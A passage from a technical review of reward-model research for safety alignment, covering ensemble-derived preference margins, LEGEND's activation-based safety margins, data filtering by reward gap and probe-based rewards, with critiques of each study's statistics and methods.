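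The model's training loss on the highest part quickly fell to nearly zero while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it had picked up superficial cues. The margin alone helped only a little, since the two responses in each pair were already far apart. Soft labels helped more because they kept the training loss from reaching zero, and combining them with the margin worked best.

For pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, the margin improved results slightly and soft labels made almost no difference. The researchers explain the improvement by saying that a margin helps the model separate similar responses. But the margin for these pairs is close to zero and barely changes the loss, so the improvement may be due to chance.

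The researchers then trained on the whole dataset in four ways: flipping suspect labels, adding the margin, doing both, and combining the margin with soft labels for pairs with a negative mean. They tested each model on the original validation labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs where the two agreed. The plain loss and the margin alone did best on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 training steps, close to one full pass over the data. Their accuracy fluctuated a lot on the other two sets, where the three methods that corrected or softened labels were stable and did better overall. The researchers conclude that the plain and margin-only models were fitting noise in the original labels.

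The reward models split into the same two groups during reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the usual drift penalty to expose the effect of each reward model. The chatbot's distance from its starting version grew rapidly and erratically late in training with the plain and margin-only reward models, but grew steadily with the other three.

GPT-4 also compared the finished chatbots on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four methods, including the margin alone, clearly beat the plain reward model on the harmful prompts. The improvement on ordinary prompts was smaller. The result on harmful prompts is the best evidence in the study that ensemble margins help with safety, but it is based on 100 prompts and one automatic judge.

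### What the margin itself contributes

In theory, the margin alone should help little. Suppose 73% of raters would prefer response A to response B. A well-trained reward model gives A a lead of about 1 point, so the ensemble's margin is 1 when the label favours A and −1 when it favours B. With these margins, the average loss is lowest when A leads by 2 points. In general, the best gap is the gap without a margin plus the margin, which is an estimate of that same gap. In this ideal case, the new reward model doubles every gap but ranks the responses in the same order.

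Real training ends well before the model reaches the ideal, so the margin can still matter by changing which pairs the model learns from first. The next table shows how strongly the plain loss and the margin loss push the scores apart in the three example pairs, assuming that the new model starts with a gap of zero and later reaches the ensemble's mean gap.

| Pair | Plain loss, at a gap of 0 | Margin loss, at a gap of 0 | Plain loss, at the ensemble's gap | Margin loss, at the ensemble's gap |
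|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study tips (mean −5.86) | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.5 |
| Running routine (mean 0.0027) | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Home address (mean 9.16) | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

At first, the margin loss gives almost no weight to the pair whose label is probably wrong, and nearly twice as much weight as the plain loss to the home address pair. Once the model's score differences match the ensemble's, all three pairs have equal weight. The margin therefore delays the influence of a wrong label without removing it, which fits the finding that a model trained with the margin alone still ends up fitting noise. Flipping the label addresses the problem directly, provided the margin changes sign too.

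These calculations assume that the margin sits inside the log-sigmoid, as in Llama 2. The paper's Equation 6 places it outside:

loss = −[log σ(reward gap) − margin].

The margin does not depend on the weights of the model in training, so in this position it would only add a constant to the loss, and the gradient and the trained model would be the same as without a margin. The most likely explanation is a misplaced bracket, because the researchers cite Llama 2 for the idea and report that the margin changed their results. They released their reward-model training code in January 2024 through MOSS-RLHF (2023). For the margin to affect training, any code that reuses the method needs to subtract it before applying the sigmoid.

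The later *APLOT* (2025) instead derives adaptive margins from optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing two distributions. It reports better performance and faster convergence than several existing techniques.

### Errors that all ten models share

The main objection to the ensemble is that its models were trained on the same labels they are used to assess. If raters favoured confident answers, for example, all ten models would probably learn to favour them too, and the mean would indicate a strong preference wherever raters chose the confident answer.

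Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's gap has an error of typical size e, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of the mean is then

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10).

Averaging the scores of ten reward models reduces the error to 32% of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 91% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The spread of the scores doesn't reflect errors that the models share, so the scores can be close together and all be wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, the spread would be less than half the size of a typical model's error.

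Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when they share a starting point. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to overrate the responses that the others picked.

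All ten of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' reward models came from a single pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles less useful than ones whose models were pretrained separately. They used groups of five large reward models to choose among candidate summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

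Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against a diverse ensemble on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the data. Averaging did not prevent this, because several of the reward models had the same bias. The researchers suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses no longer resemble the training data.

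Margin annotation is a less demanding test than this, because the ensemble scores pairs already in the dataset rather than responses optimized to exploit its mistakes. The list problem shows that agreement within an ensemble is poor evidence that its members are right, but it does not show that the margins on HH-RLHF are wrong.

Using models from different families may not be enough either. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) ranked preference pairs by reward gap using models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families. They used each family's ranking to select 10% of a dataset, and reward models trained on the three selections scored 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% on RewardBench. They infer that pairs that are hard for one model are generally hard for all. The inference is indirect, since different selections can give similar scores,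 and Tulu 3 is itself built on a Llama model. If they are right, changing the model family would remove fewer shared errors than one might hope.

The comparison with GPT-4 used validation pairs that the ten models had never seen, but the margins used in training came from pairs they had already learned from. A model's gap on a familiar pair is probably biased towards the recorded label, so wrong labels may get higher means in the training set than the validation results suggest. Developers could avoid this by training each model on a different random half of the data and averaging, for each pair, only the scores from models that had not seen it. That would leave about five scores per pair. Biases that run through the whole dataset would remain, and only outside information can correct those.

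### Predicting margins from 3,000 hand-labelled pairs

A small set of human margins is one source of such information. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a model in two stages to predict margins. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict which response in a pair people preferred, using more than 849,000 pairs from nine datasets. The model processes both responses together, followed by a special token, and its internal representation of that token summarises the preference. This stage took over 36 hours on eight A800 GPUs.

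Four students then rated 3,200 pairs on the same four levels as Llama 2's annotators. The researchers trained the model on 3,000 of these ratings and tested it on the rest. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.604 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. With only about 200 test pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Skipping the first stage gave lower correlations at every number of training labels.

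Wang, Gan and colleagues used the predicted margins to train two chatbots with SimPO, a variant of DPO that normally subtracts the same margin from every pair. The table gives the chatbots' win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for response length.

| Source of the margin | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
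| Same for every pair | 44.7 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Predicted, without the first stage | 43.2 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| Predicted, with both stages | 45.6 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 22.8 |

The better predictor beat the constant margin in all four columns, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The weaker predictor did slightly better than the constant on Mistral and worse on Llama 3. A margin that varies from pair to pair is not automatically better than a constant one, and its accuracy seems to matter. The gains are small, and on Arena Hard they are within the margin of error of about three points that Nvidia reported for its own models on that benchmark.

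The students rated the overall difference between responses, so these margins measure general preference. The researchers did not test them on safety. A developer who wanted safety margins could instead have people rate a few thousand safety pairs. This is far less work than rating a whole dataset, but it exposes the raters to the same harmful material.

### Keeping only the widest gaps

Researchers can also use reward gaps to choose which pairs to keep. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted the pairs by its reward gap and trained a second reward model on those with the widest gaps. They then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot against the second model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's response to the dataset's chosen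 response. For each method, they report the share of data that worked best.

| Base model | All pairs | Random selection | Widest gaps | Share kept, widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Filtering improved the win rate by 5 to 11 points over the full dataset, though it hardly changed the reward models' accuracy. On harmlessness prompts alone, the improvement ranged from 3.5 points for OpenLLaMA to 16.4 for Mistral. Some of the gain may be luck, since a random selection also beat the full dataset by 4.5 points on Mistral. With DPO, filtering raised Llama 2's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%.

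Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on less than 40%, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. Among the fifth with the widest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on over half and agreed with the labels 83% of the time.

The method ignores the sign of the gap, which is risky. A pair like the study tips, with a gap of −5.86, would count as one of the clearest in the dataset and keep its wrong label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues would flip the label, but flipping is also risky when a dataset mixes two kinds of preference. HH-RLHF has almost three helpful pairs for every harmless one, and a reward model trained on the mixture might wrongly favour a detailed answer over a refusal. Flipping the label would then teach a model trained on that pair to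 comply with a harmful request. Lin and colleagues kept the original proportions of helpful and harmless pairs, which at least stops the filter from discarding most of one kind.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for filtering is weaker than their results. They consider the difference between the loss from a single label and the loss averaged over many raters, which is (1 − p) × reward gap, where p is the probability that raters prefer the chosen response. To find the average square of this difference, they multiply one average involving p by another involving the gap, as though the two were unrelated, but in the Bradley-Terry model the gap determines p. Once p depends on the gap, the difference is zero for a tied pair, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then shrinks. This justifies keeping pairs with very wide gaps but gives no reason to discard near-ties.

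Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite filter, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps because these produce the largest gradients. They calculate the gaps from the probabilities of a language model trained with DPO. On four datasets, reward models trained on this tenth scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on RewardBench's safety category than models trained on all the data, but their overall scores were higher on only one dataset. On Anthropic's data, training on the selected tenth gave an overall score of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full dataset.

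This seems to contradict the earlier results, since Lin and colleagues found that keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps in HH-RLHF reduced accuracy to below 50%. The difference may arise because their reward model had trained on the labels it was ranking, so a narrow gap often meant that a label was inconsistent with the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a separately trained model, whose narrow gaps may more often indicate pairs that are difficult but correctly labelled. They also tested on RewardBench, whereas Lin and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF's own labels. Using a margin keeps every pair in the training set, so there is no need to choose between the filters.

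## Reading a safety margin from a language model's activations

Reward models trained on a dataset's labels tend to share the dataset's mistakes. LEGEND, which Feng and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025, instead derives its margins from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a response. The researchers look for a direction in these activations that separates refusals from harmful answers. A pair's safety margin then depends on how far apart its two responses lie along that direction.

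### Safety as a direction

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each activation has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The last token's activation is a convenient summary of a response because the model can use all the earlier tokens to compute it.

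LEGEND relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature of a text, such as its topic, tone or safety, has its own direction in this space. An activation is then a weighted sum:

activation = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ.

Each A is the direction of one feature, and its weight w measures how strongly the text has that feature. If safety is one of these features, two responses differ in safety by the difference between their safety weights. Other researchers had already steered models with such directions, for example by adding a safety vector to the activations while the model generates text, but Feng and colleagues use the direction only to measure safety.

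### From 500 questions to ten bins

The researchers first needed a model that would answer harmful questions, so they took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. To get harmful responses, they had this model, the annotator, answer about 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. To get harmless responses, they prompted it with a refusal template such as "I cannot answer that".

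They then fed each request back into the annotator with each of its two answers and recorded the last token's activation. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

V = average of (harmless activation − harmful activation) over all the requests

safety direction u = V / length of V

projection of a new pair = (chosen activation − rejected activation) · u.

The dot in the last line multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Finally, the researchers sort the dataset's pairs by projection and divide them into ten bins of equal size. Pairs in the lowest bin get a margin of 0.1, those in the next bin 0.2, and so on up to 1.

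As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. For one harmful request, the harmless activation is (4, 5) and the harmful one is (0, 2), so the difference is (4, 3). For a second request, they are (3, 6) and (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 5). The average difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the safety direction (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the result of applying this direction to three new pairs and sorting them into three bins.

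| Pair | Chosen minus rejected | Length of the difference | Projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal chosen over toxic gas instructions | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Courteous refusal chosen over a lecturing one | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Instructions chosen over a refusal by mistake | (−3, −4) | 5 | −5 | 0.33 |

The two refusals are far apart, but the difference between them is at right angles to the safety direction, so its projection onto that direction is 0. The mislabelled pair has a negative projection, which reveals the mistake and distinguishes it from this pair in a way that plain distance would not.

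Binning then discards much of this information. The mislabelled pair gets a positive margin, and the two equally safe refusals get 0.67 only because they rank second of three. A LEGEND margin therefore shows where a pair ranks in its dataset, not how much safer one response is than the other. Even if every pair were a near-tie, a tenth would still get a margin of 1.

Averaging over many requests is meant to isolate safety. Topic mostly cancels because both answers in a pair respond to the same request. But anything besides safety that consistently separates the two sets of answers also stays in the direction. Here the harmless answers all follow a refusal template, so the direction could also reflect phrases like "I cannot" or answer length.

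### Accuracy on two safety datasets

Feng and colleagues tested LEGEND on Harmless, with 12,254 single-turn pairs for training and 662 for testing, and on 10,000 pairs from Safe-RLHF, of which they held out 1,000. They trained seven reward models with the margin loss and compared LEGEND's margins against no margin and against averaged reward gaps from one, two or three reward models. The original ensemble had ten models, but they stopped at three because of the training time. The table shows accuracy on the test pairs, in percent.

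| Reward model | Harmless, no margin | Harmless, ensemble of three | Harmless, LEGEND | Safe-RLHF, no margin | Safe-RLHF, ensemble of three | Safe-RLHF, LEGEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 69.27 | 70.03 | 72.92 | 53.56 | 52.40 | 53.73 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 70.93 | 73.43 | 72.92 | 57.88 | 63.09 | 59.63 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.82 | 74.29 | 74.35 | 58.09 | 62.97 | 63.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.66 | 75.47 | 73.70 | 68.84 | 70.37 | 70.88 |
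| Qwen 0.5B | 72.35 | 73.44 | 72.49 | 64.14 | 65.00 | 64.34 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 72.49 | 72.59 | 72.77 | 68.81 | 69.77 | 69.36 |
| Qwen 4B | 72.40 | 73.91 | 72.73 | 68.34 | 69.71 | 69.65 |
| Average gain, Pythia and Llama | – | 1.89 | 2.05 | – | 2.62 | 2.34 |
| Average gain, all seven | – | 1.46 | 1.28 | – | 1.95 | 1.63 |

The paper's main text covers only the Pythia and Llama models, where LEGEND beats the ensemble on Harmless but loses to it on Safe-RLHF. The Qwen results are in an appendix. When they are included, the ensemble has the higher average on both datasets and wins on four of the seven models on each. On the Qwen models alone, LEGEND gains only 0.25 points on Harmless and 0.69 on Safe-RLHF.

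Feng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between LEGEND and the three-model ensemble. This makes it hard to argue that either method is clearly better, but they may not be equally good, because seven noisy comparisons could easily miss a real difference of half a point.

LEGEND's advantage over training without a margin is statistically significant by the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they consistently favour one method. On each dataset, all seven models do better with LEGEND, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if each difference were equally likely to go either way. But the test treats the seven models as independent. They were all trained with the same margins and tested on the same pairs, so a quirk in either could favour LEGEND in all seven comparisons. With 662 test pairs, an accuracy near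 73% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, larger than most of the gains on Harmless.

More than half of LEGEND's total gain across the four models in the main text comes from one result, the 5.39-point improvement for Pythia 2.8B on Safe-RLHF. The average gain for the other three models is 1.32 points.

### Choosing among up to 256 responses

The researchers next used each reward model to pick the best of n candidate responses, a method called best-of-n sampling. A 6-billion-parameter Pythia chatbot wrote 32, 64, 128 or 256 candidates for each of 100 questions from Safe-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the LEGEND reward model's pick with another reward model's pick and chose the more harmless one.

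With 128 or 256 candidates, LEGEND's win rate was 7 to 14 points higher than training without a margin for the Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 4B reward models. Its advantage over the three-model ensemble was about 3 points. These figures are probably wins minus losses, in which case each has a standard error of about eight points on 100 questions. The larger gains over no margin are therefore suggestive, but the advantage over the ensemble could easily be chance.

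The share of ties fell as the number of candidates rose, in one comparison from 44% to 31%. Any two reward models that differ will pick the same response less often when they have more to choose from, but Feng and colleagues take the drop as a sign that a larger pool helps the LEGEND reward model find better responses.

LEGEND sometimes lost when there were 32 or 64 candidates. The researchers read these cases and found that its reward model had chosen harmless but irrelevant responses. GPT-4 preferred the rival's more relevant response even when it was potentially harmful, although GPT-4 had been told to judge harmlessness. A safety margin strengthens a reward model's preference for safer responses but not for relevant ones, and off-topic answers are usually very safe. To prevent such choices, developers who use safety margins would need a separate helpfulness reward or margins that also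 cover relevance.

### Removing parts of the method

Feng and colleagues tested which steps matter by leaving out the projection or the bins, and by changing the number of bins. They also repeated everything with Llama 2 13B as the annotator. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over training without a margin, in points, for the three Pythia models and Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Safe-RLHF, 7B annotator | Safe-RLHF, 13B annotator | Harmless, 7B annotator | Harmless, 13B annotator |
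|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | −1.04 | −0.39 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Projection, no bins | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| 3 bins | 1.69 | −0.61 | 0.07 | 1.49 |
| 5 bins | 1.99 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 7 bins | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| 10 bins | 2.34 | −0.11 | 2.05 | 1.36 |

The evidence for the projection is fairly consistent. Without it, the gain is 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than with the unbinned projection in all four columns, and negative in three of them. But part of this drop may come from margins that were too big, rather than from mixing safety with other features. The researchers say the version without projection uses the difference between the activations directly, which is a list of numbers and cannot serve as a margin. They presumably used its length, which is never negative and always at least as large as the projection.

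The results for bins are much harder to explain. On Safe-RLHF, five bins gain 1.99 points, seven gain nothing and ten gain 2.34. All three versions use the same projections in the same order and differ only in rounding. Moving from seven bins to ten changes a pair's margin by at most 0.13, which changes how strongly the pair pushes on the scores by about 0.03 at most. Yet Pythia 2.8B scored 58.18% with seven bins and 63.48% with ten. Such a small change in the margins is unlikely to raise accuracy by five points, so most of the jump is probably chance variation between training runs. If chance can move one model's result by five points, it can also account for many of the gains attributed to LEGEND.

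Feng and colleagues conclude that binning makes the method more stable by removing noise from similar projections. They also suggest that larger reward models benefit from more bins, but the full results don't support this. On Safe-RLHF, the smallest model did best with five bins and Llama 2 7B with ten, whereas on Harmless the smallest model did best with ten and Llama 2 7B with seven.

The main experiments use ten bins, which is also the setting with the highest average in both columns for the 7B annotator. The researchers describe only training and test sets, and mention no separate validation data for choosing the number of bins. If they chose ten after seeing the test results, the gains reported in the main experiments are somewhat too high. Averaged over all four bin settings, the 7B annotator's gain is 1.50 points on Safe-RLHF and 1.16 on Harmless. These averages are probably better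 estimates of the gain a new user would get.

The 13B annotator did worse than the 7B one on Safe-RLHF, with an average gain of about zero over the four bin settings, but slightly better on Harmless, with an average gain of 1.39 points. To explain its weaker results, Feng and colleagues note that its projections cluster more tightly around the middle. They suggest choosing annotators with low kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, but two annotators are too few to support a selection rule. Equal-sized bins also depend only on the order of the projections, so binning discards the shape of their distribution before training. And the kurtosis gap is widest on Harmless (0.33 for the 7B model and 2.91 for the 13B), where the 13B annotator did best.

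### The scale of the margins

LEGEND's margins are much smaller than those of a reward-model ensemble. At a reward gap of 0, training pushes a pair's scores apart with a strength of 0.525 if the margin is 0.1 and 0.731 if the margin is 1. The clearest pair in the dataset therefore has only 1.4 times as much influence as the least clear one at the start of training. For the ensemble's three example pairs, the strength ranged from almost 0 to almost 1.

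Small, positive margins limit both the harm from a bad annotation and the benefit of a good one. LEGEND's lowest margin is 0.1, so unlike the ensemble, it never gives a mislabelled pair a negative margin. Training on such a pair therefore pushes the scores in the wrong direction slightly more than it would with no margin. Dividing the raw projections by a constant, instead of sorting them into bins, would keep their sign.

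This difference in scale complicates the paper's comparisons. Feng and colleagues seem to have trained with the ensemble's reward gaps at their original size, but with LEGEND's projections rescaled to between 0.1 and 1. They binned the ensemble's margins only when comparing them with human annotations. Some of the difference in results between the two methods may therefore come from scale and not from which pairs each method rates as clearest. Scale may also account for some of the difference when LEGEND was tested without bins, because removing the bins also removed the rescaling.

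Feng and colleagues didn't test two useful controls. One would give every pair the same margin of 0.55, LEGEND's average, and the other would shuffle LEGEND's ten margins at random among the pairs. If a reward model gained just as much from either, the projections would be contributing nothing. Without these controls, the accuracy results can't separate the effect of knowing which pairs differ most in safety from the effect of having a small positive margin.

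### Whether one direction covers every harm

LEGEND measures racist abuse, bomb-making instructions and tax fraud along a single direction in the model's activations, which it derives from AdvBench. Feng and colleagues found that 33.65% of AdvBench's requests concern malicious software and security flaws, while 2.88% concern prejudice and offensive language. In Harmless, 1.06% concern software and security, and 31.57% concern prejudice and offensive language. The researchers argue that LEGEND's gains despite this mismatch support treating safety as a single feature. Accuracy figures for each type of harm would strengthen the argument, since an average gain of one or two points could hide a loss on prejudice.

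Later research partly supports the single direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes, one for each type of harm, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe is a classifier that weights the numbers in an activation and adds them up, so its weights also define a direction. At almost every layer, one shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probes. This may overstate the similarity between harms, because the researchers used only ten prompts per type and contrasted every type with ordinary requests from Alpaca. Whatever distinguishes Alpaca requests from the harmful prompts would appear in all 55 probes.

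Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still highly accurate, so the first direction did not contain all the information about harm. On two unfamiliar datasets, the original probes' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied what a shared direction leaves out. They wrote pairs of requests that differed only in harmful intent, such as growing cannabis and growing tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. From these pairs they calculated a general harm direction and a direction for each of 11 categories. They subtracted the general part from each category's direction and added the remainder to a model's activations while it read harmless requests.

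For some categories, the remainder alone led the model to classify more harmless requests as potentially harmful. In all three models tested, the effect was largest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmless requests classified as potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points. For several other categories, including malware and fraud, the effect was weak or absent.

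This is a worry for LEGEND because its direction comes from a collection dominated by malware and other illegal activity, while nearly a third of the pairs in Harmless involve prejudice or offensive language. If hateful responses differ from safe ones partly along a separate direction, LEGEND will understate their margins. The size of the problem is unknown, because Park and colleagues studied requests and LEGEND measures activations at the end of a response. A developer could check by computing a direction for each category and comparing the rankings.

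Even within one category, the mean difference may be a poor basis for margins. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares linear probes with mean-difference directions, the kind LEGEND uses. It reports that in a Gemma model, probes separated the two classes well, but projections onto the mean difference overlapped heavily. The signal was spread weakly over many dimensions, which a trained probe can combine but an average cannot. Some annotator models might therefore give poor margins even though they represent the harm well.

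Trained probes often learn superficial patterns. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training set, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. LEGEND has fewer ways to overfit because it only takes an average, but it also computes that average on one kind of data and applies it to another.

### Refusal and harmlessness

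LEGEND's direction may measure refusal more than safety, because every harmless answer used to find it is a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. When they shifted a model's activations along the harmfulness direction, the model treated harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting activations along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instruction harmful. They warn that researchers often use the refusal direction as if it represented harmfulness.

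Refusal also involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changed a Llama model's activations. They found one dominant direction that predicted refusals and smaller ones for features such as role-playing and fictional framing. They conclude that a single probe direction blends several of these features.

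Feng and colleagues print three randomly selected pairs with LEGEND's margins, which they consider consistent with human judgment.

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Offers to help and asks for the question | Declines to give the address | 0.0 |
| A user praises the Ku Klux Klan | Asks why the user would say this | Praises the Klan's policies | 0.4 |
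| The best time of day to rob a shop | Says it doesn't know about stealing | Discusses how to avoid being noticed | 0.9 |

The margin of 0.0 suggests that the released values run from 0 to 0.9 instead of 0.1 to 1, which makes little difference to training. In the first pair, the rejected response is the safer one, so the lowest possible margin is appropriate. The third pair's margin also fits. But the second pair's margin is only 0.4, even though its rejected response endorses a racist terrorist group. That puts the pair in the fifth bin, and half the pairs in the dataset got a larger margin.

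A direction that mainly measured refusal would produce this pattern, because the chosen response to the robbery question is close to a refusal and the one about the Klan is not. Three examples are too few to tell, but it would be easy to check by replacing the template refusals with varied safe answers, such as warnings, redirections and partial help, and recalculating the direction.

The same doubt applies to Safety Representation Ranking, which Du, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*. They trained a small network on a frozen language model's activations to pick the safer of two responses, and it was right 88% to 90% of the time on three benchmarks. However, the safe responses they kept all contained words like "Sorry" or "unable", and the harmful ones all contained words like "sure" or "certainly". A program that searched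 for those words might do just as well. When they trained the network on one benchmark and tested it on another, average accuracy was between 77% and 86%.

### Finding a suitable annotator

LEGEND requires an annotator that follows instructions but does not refuse harmful ones. Most current chat models have safety training, so Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model instead. Developers could instead take the harmful answers from another model or an existing dataset, since the annotator only has to read them. They could also use a chat model that no longer refuses because its refusal direction has been deleted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes a probe of such a model, a modified Llama 3 8B. Given one harmful and one benign response, the probe scored the harmful one higher 89% of the time, so a model that no longer refuses can evidently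 still represent harm.

The experiments with LEGEND are also small by current standards. The largest reward model had 7 billion parameters, the chatbot had 6 billion, and both the Pythia and Llama 2 families date from 2023. Without margins, Pythia 410M was right on only 53.56% of Safe-RLHF pairs, barely above chance, so its results are weak evidence of how margins would affect a capable reward model. The researchers judged reinforcement learning too slow and unstable to test, so the only evidence about finished chatbots comes from best-of-n.

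### Other rewards read from activations

Several teams have since turned activations into rewards, usually by training a probe on labelled examples instead of averaging differences. The closest to margin annotation is a method by Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They trained one linear classifier per layer on the last token's activations, using labelled safety pairs, and combined the layers' outputs into a safety score. The gap between two responses' scores then set the soft label for DPO:

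p = σ(α × safety score gap).

α controls how quickly confidence increases with the gap, so the safety score serves as a margin. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over three prompt sets and two automatic judges.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.7 | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-n with the safety score | 25.1 | 36.3 | 14.4 |
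| DPO with soft labels from the safety score | 21.4 | 24.6 | 7.2 |
| DPO with fresh responses and a 7B reward model | 17.1 | 22.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports an average of 5.9 for Qwen with soft labels, but its six individual results average 7.2. Soft labels beat ordinary DPO on all three models, though by only one point on Llama 2 13B. Best-of-n barely helped the 13B model, so a larger model's activations did not make a better reward here either. The method did worse than a separately trained reward model in every case, but Deng and colleagues estimate that it needed about 1/300 of the computation.

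The soft labels account for only part of the improvement, because Deng and colleagues also built new preference pairs by sampling responses and ranking them with the safety score. On Llama 2 7B, ordinary DPO on these new pairs lowered the unsafe share from 25.7% to 22.8%, and adding soft labels lowered it to 21.4%. The new pairs therefore reduced the unsafe share about twice as much as the soft labels did.

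Deng and colleagues' experiments also support LEGEND's use of the last token. When they averaged the activations over all tokens, best-of-n often did worse, and on one set of prompts it picked more unsafe responses than the base model produced by itself. They suggest that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. Using only the final layer also gave more toxic results than combining all the layers.

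Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose the preferred response, but not to measure how strongly to prefer it. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and no alignment training wrote five replies to each toxic comment. The reply the probe scored lowest became the chosen one, and the reply it scored highest became the rejected one. After DPO, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier picked the replies. The comparison favours the classifier because it also supplied the probe's training labels and judged the final replies. Averaging ten probes gave 15%, no better than using one. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and tested on 100 prompts, so these differences are imprecise.

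Activation-based rewards also work on a somewhat larger model, at least for factual accuracy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate a more expensive grader that checked claims by searching the web, then used the probes as the reward when training Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements. The complete system, which also uses probes to flag doubtful claims as the model writes, produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Scoring a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the grader. The probes' outputs were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the corrections they scored at 0.7 were good. Calibration is useful for soft labels, but a calibrated probability that a response is safe does not measure how dangerous an unsafe response would be.

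Some methods need very few labels. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds a reward from the average activations of a handful of examples, so defining a separate reward for each type of harm would require little labeling.

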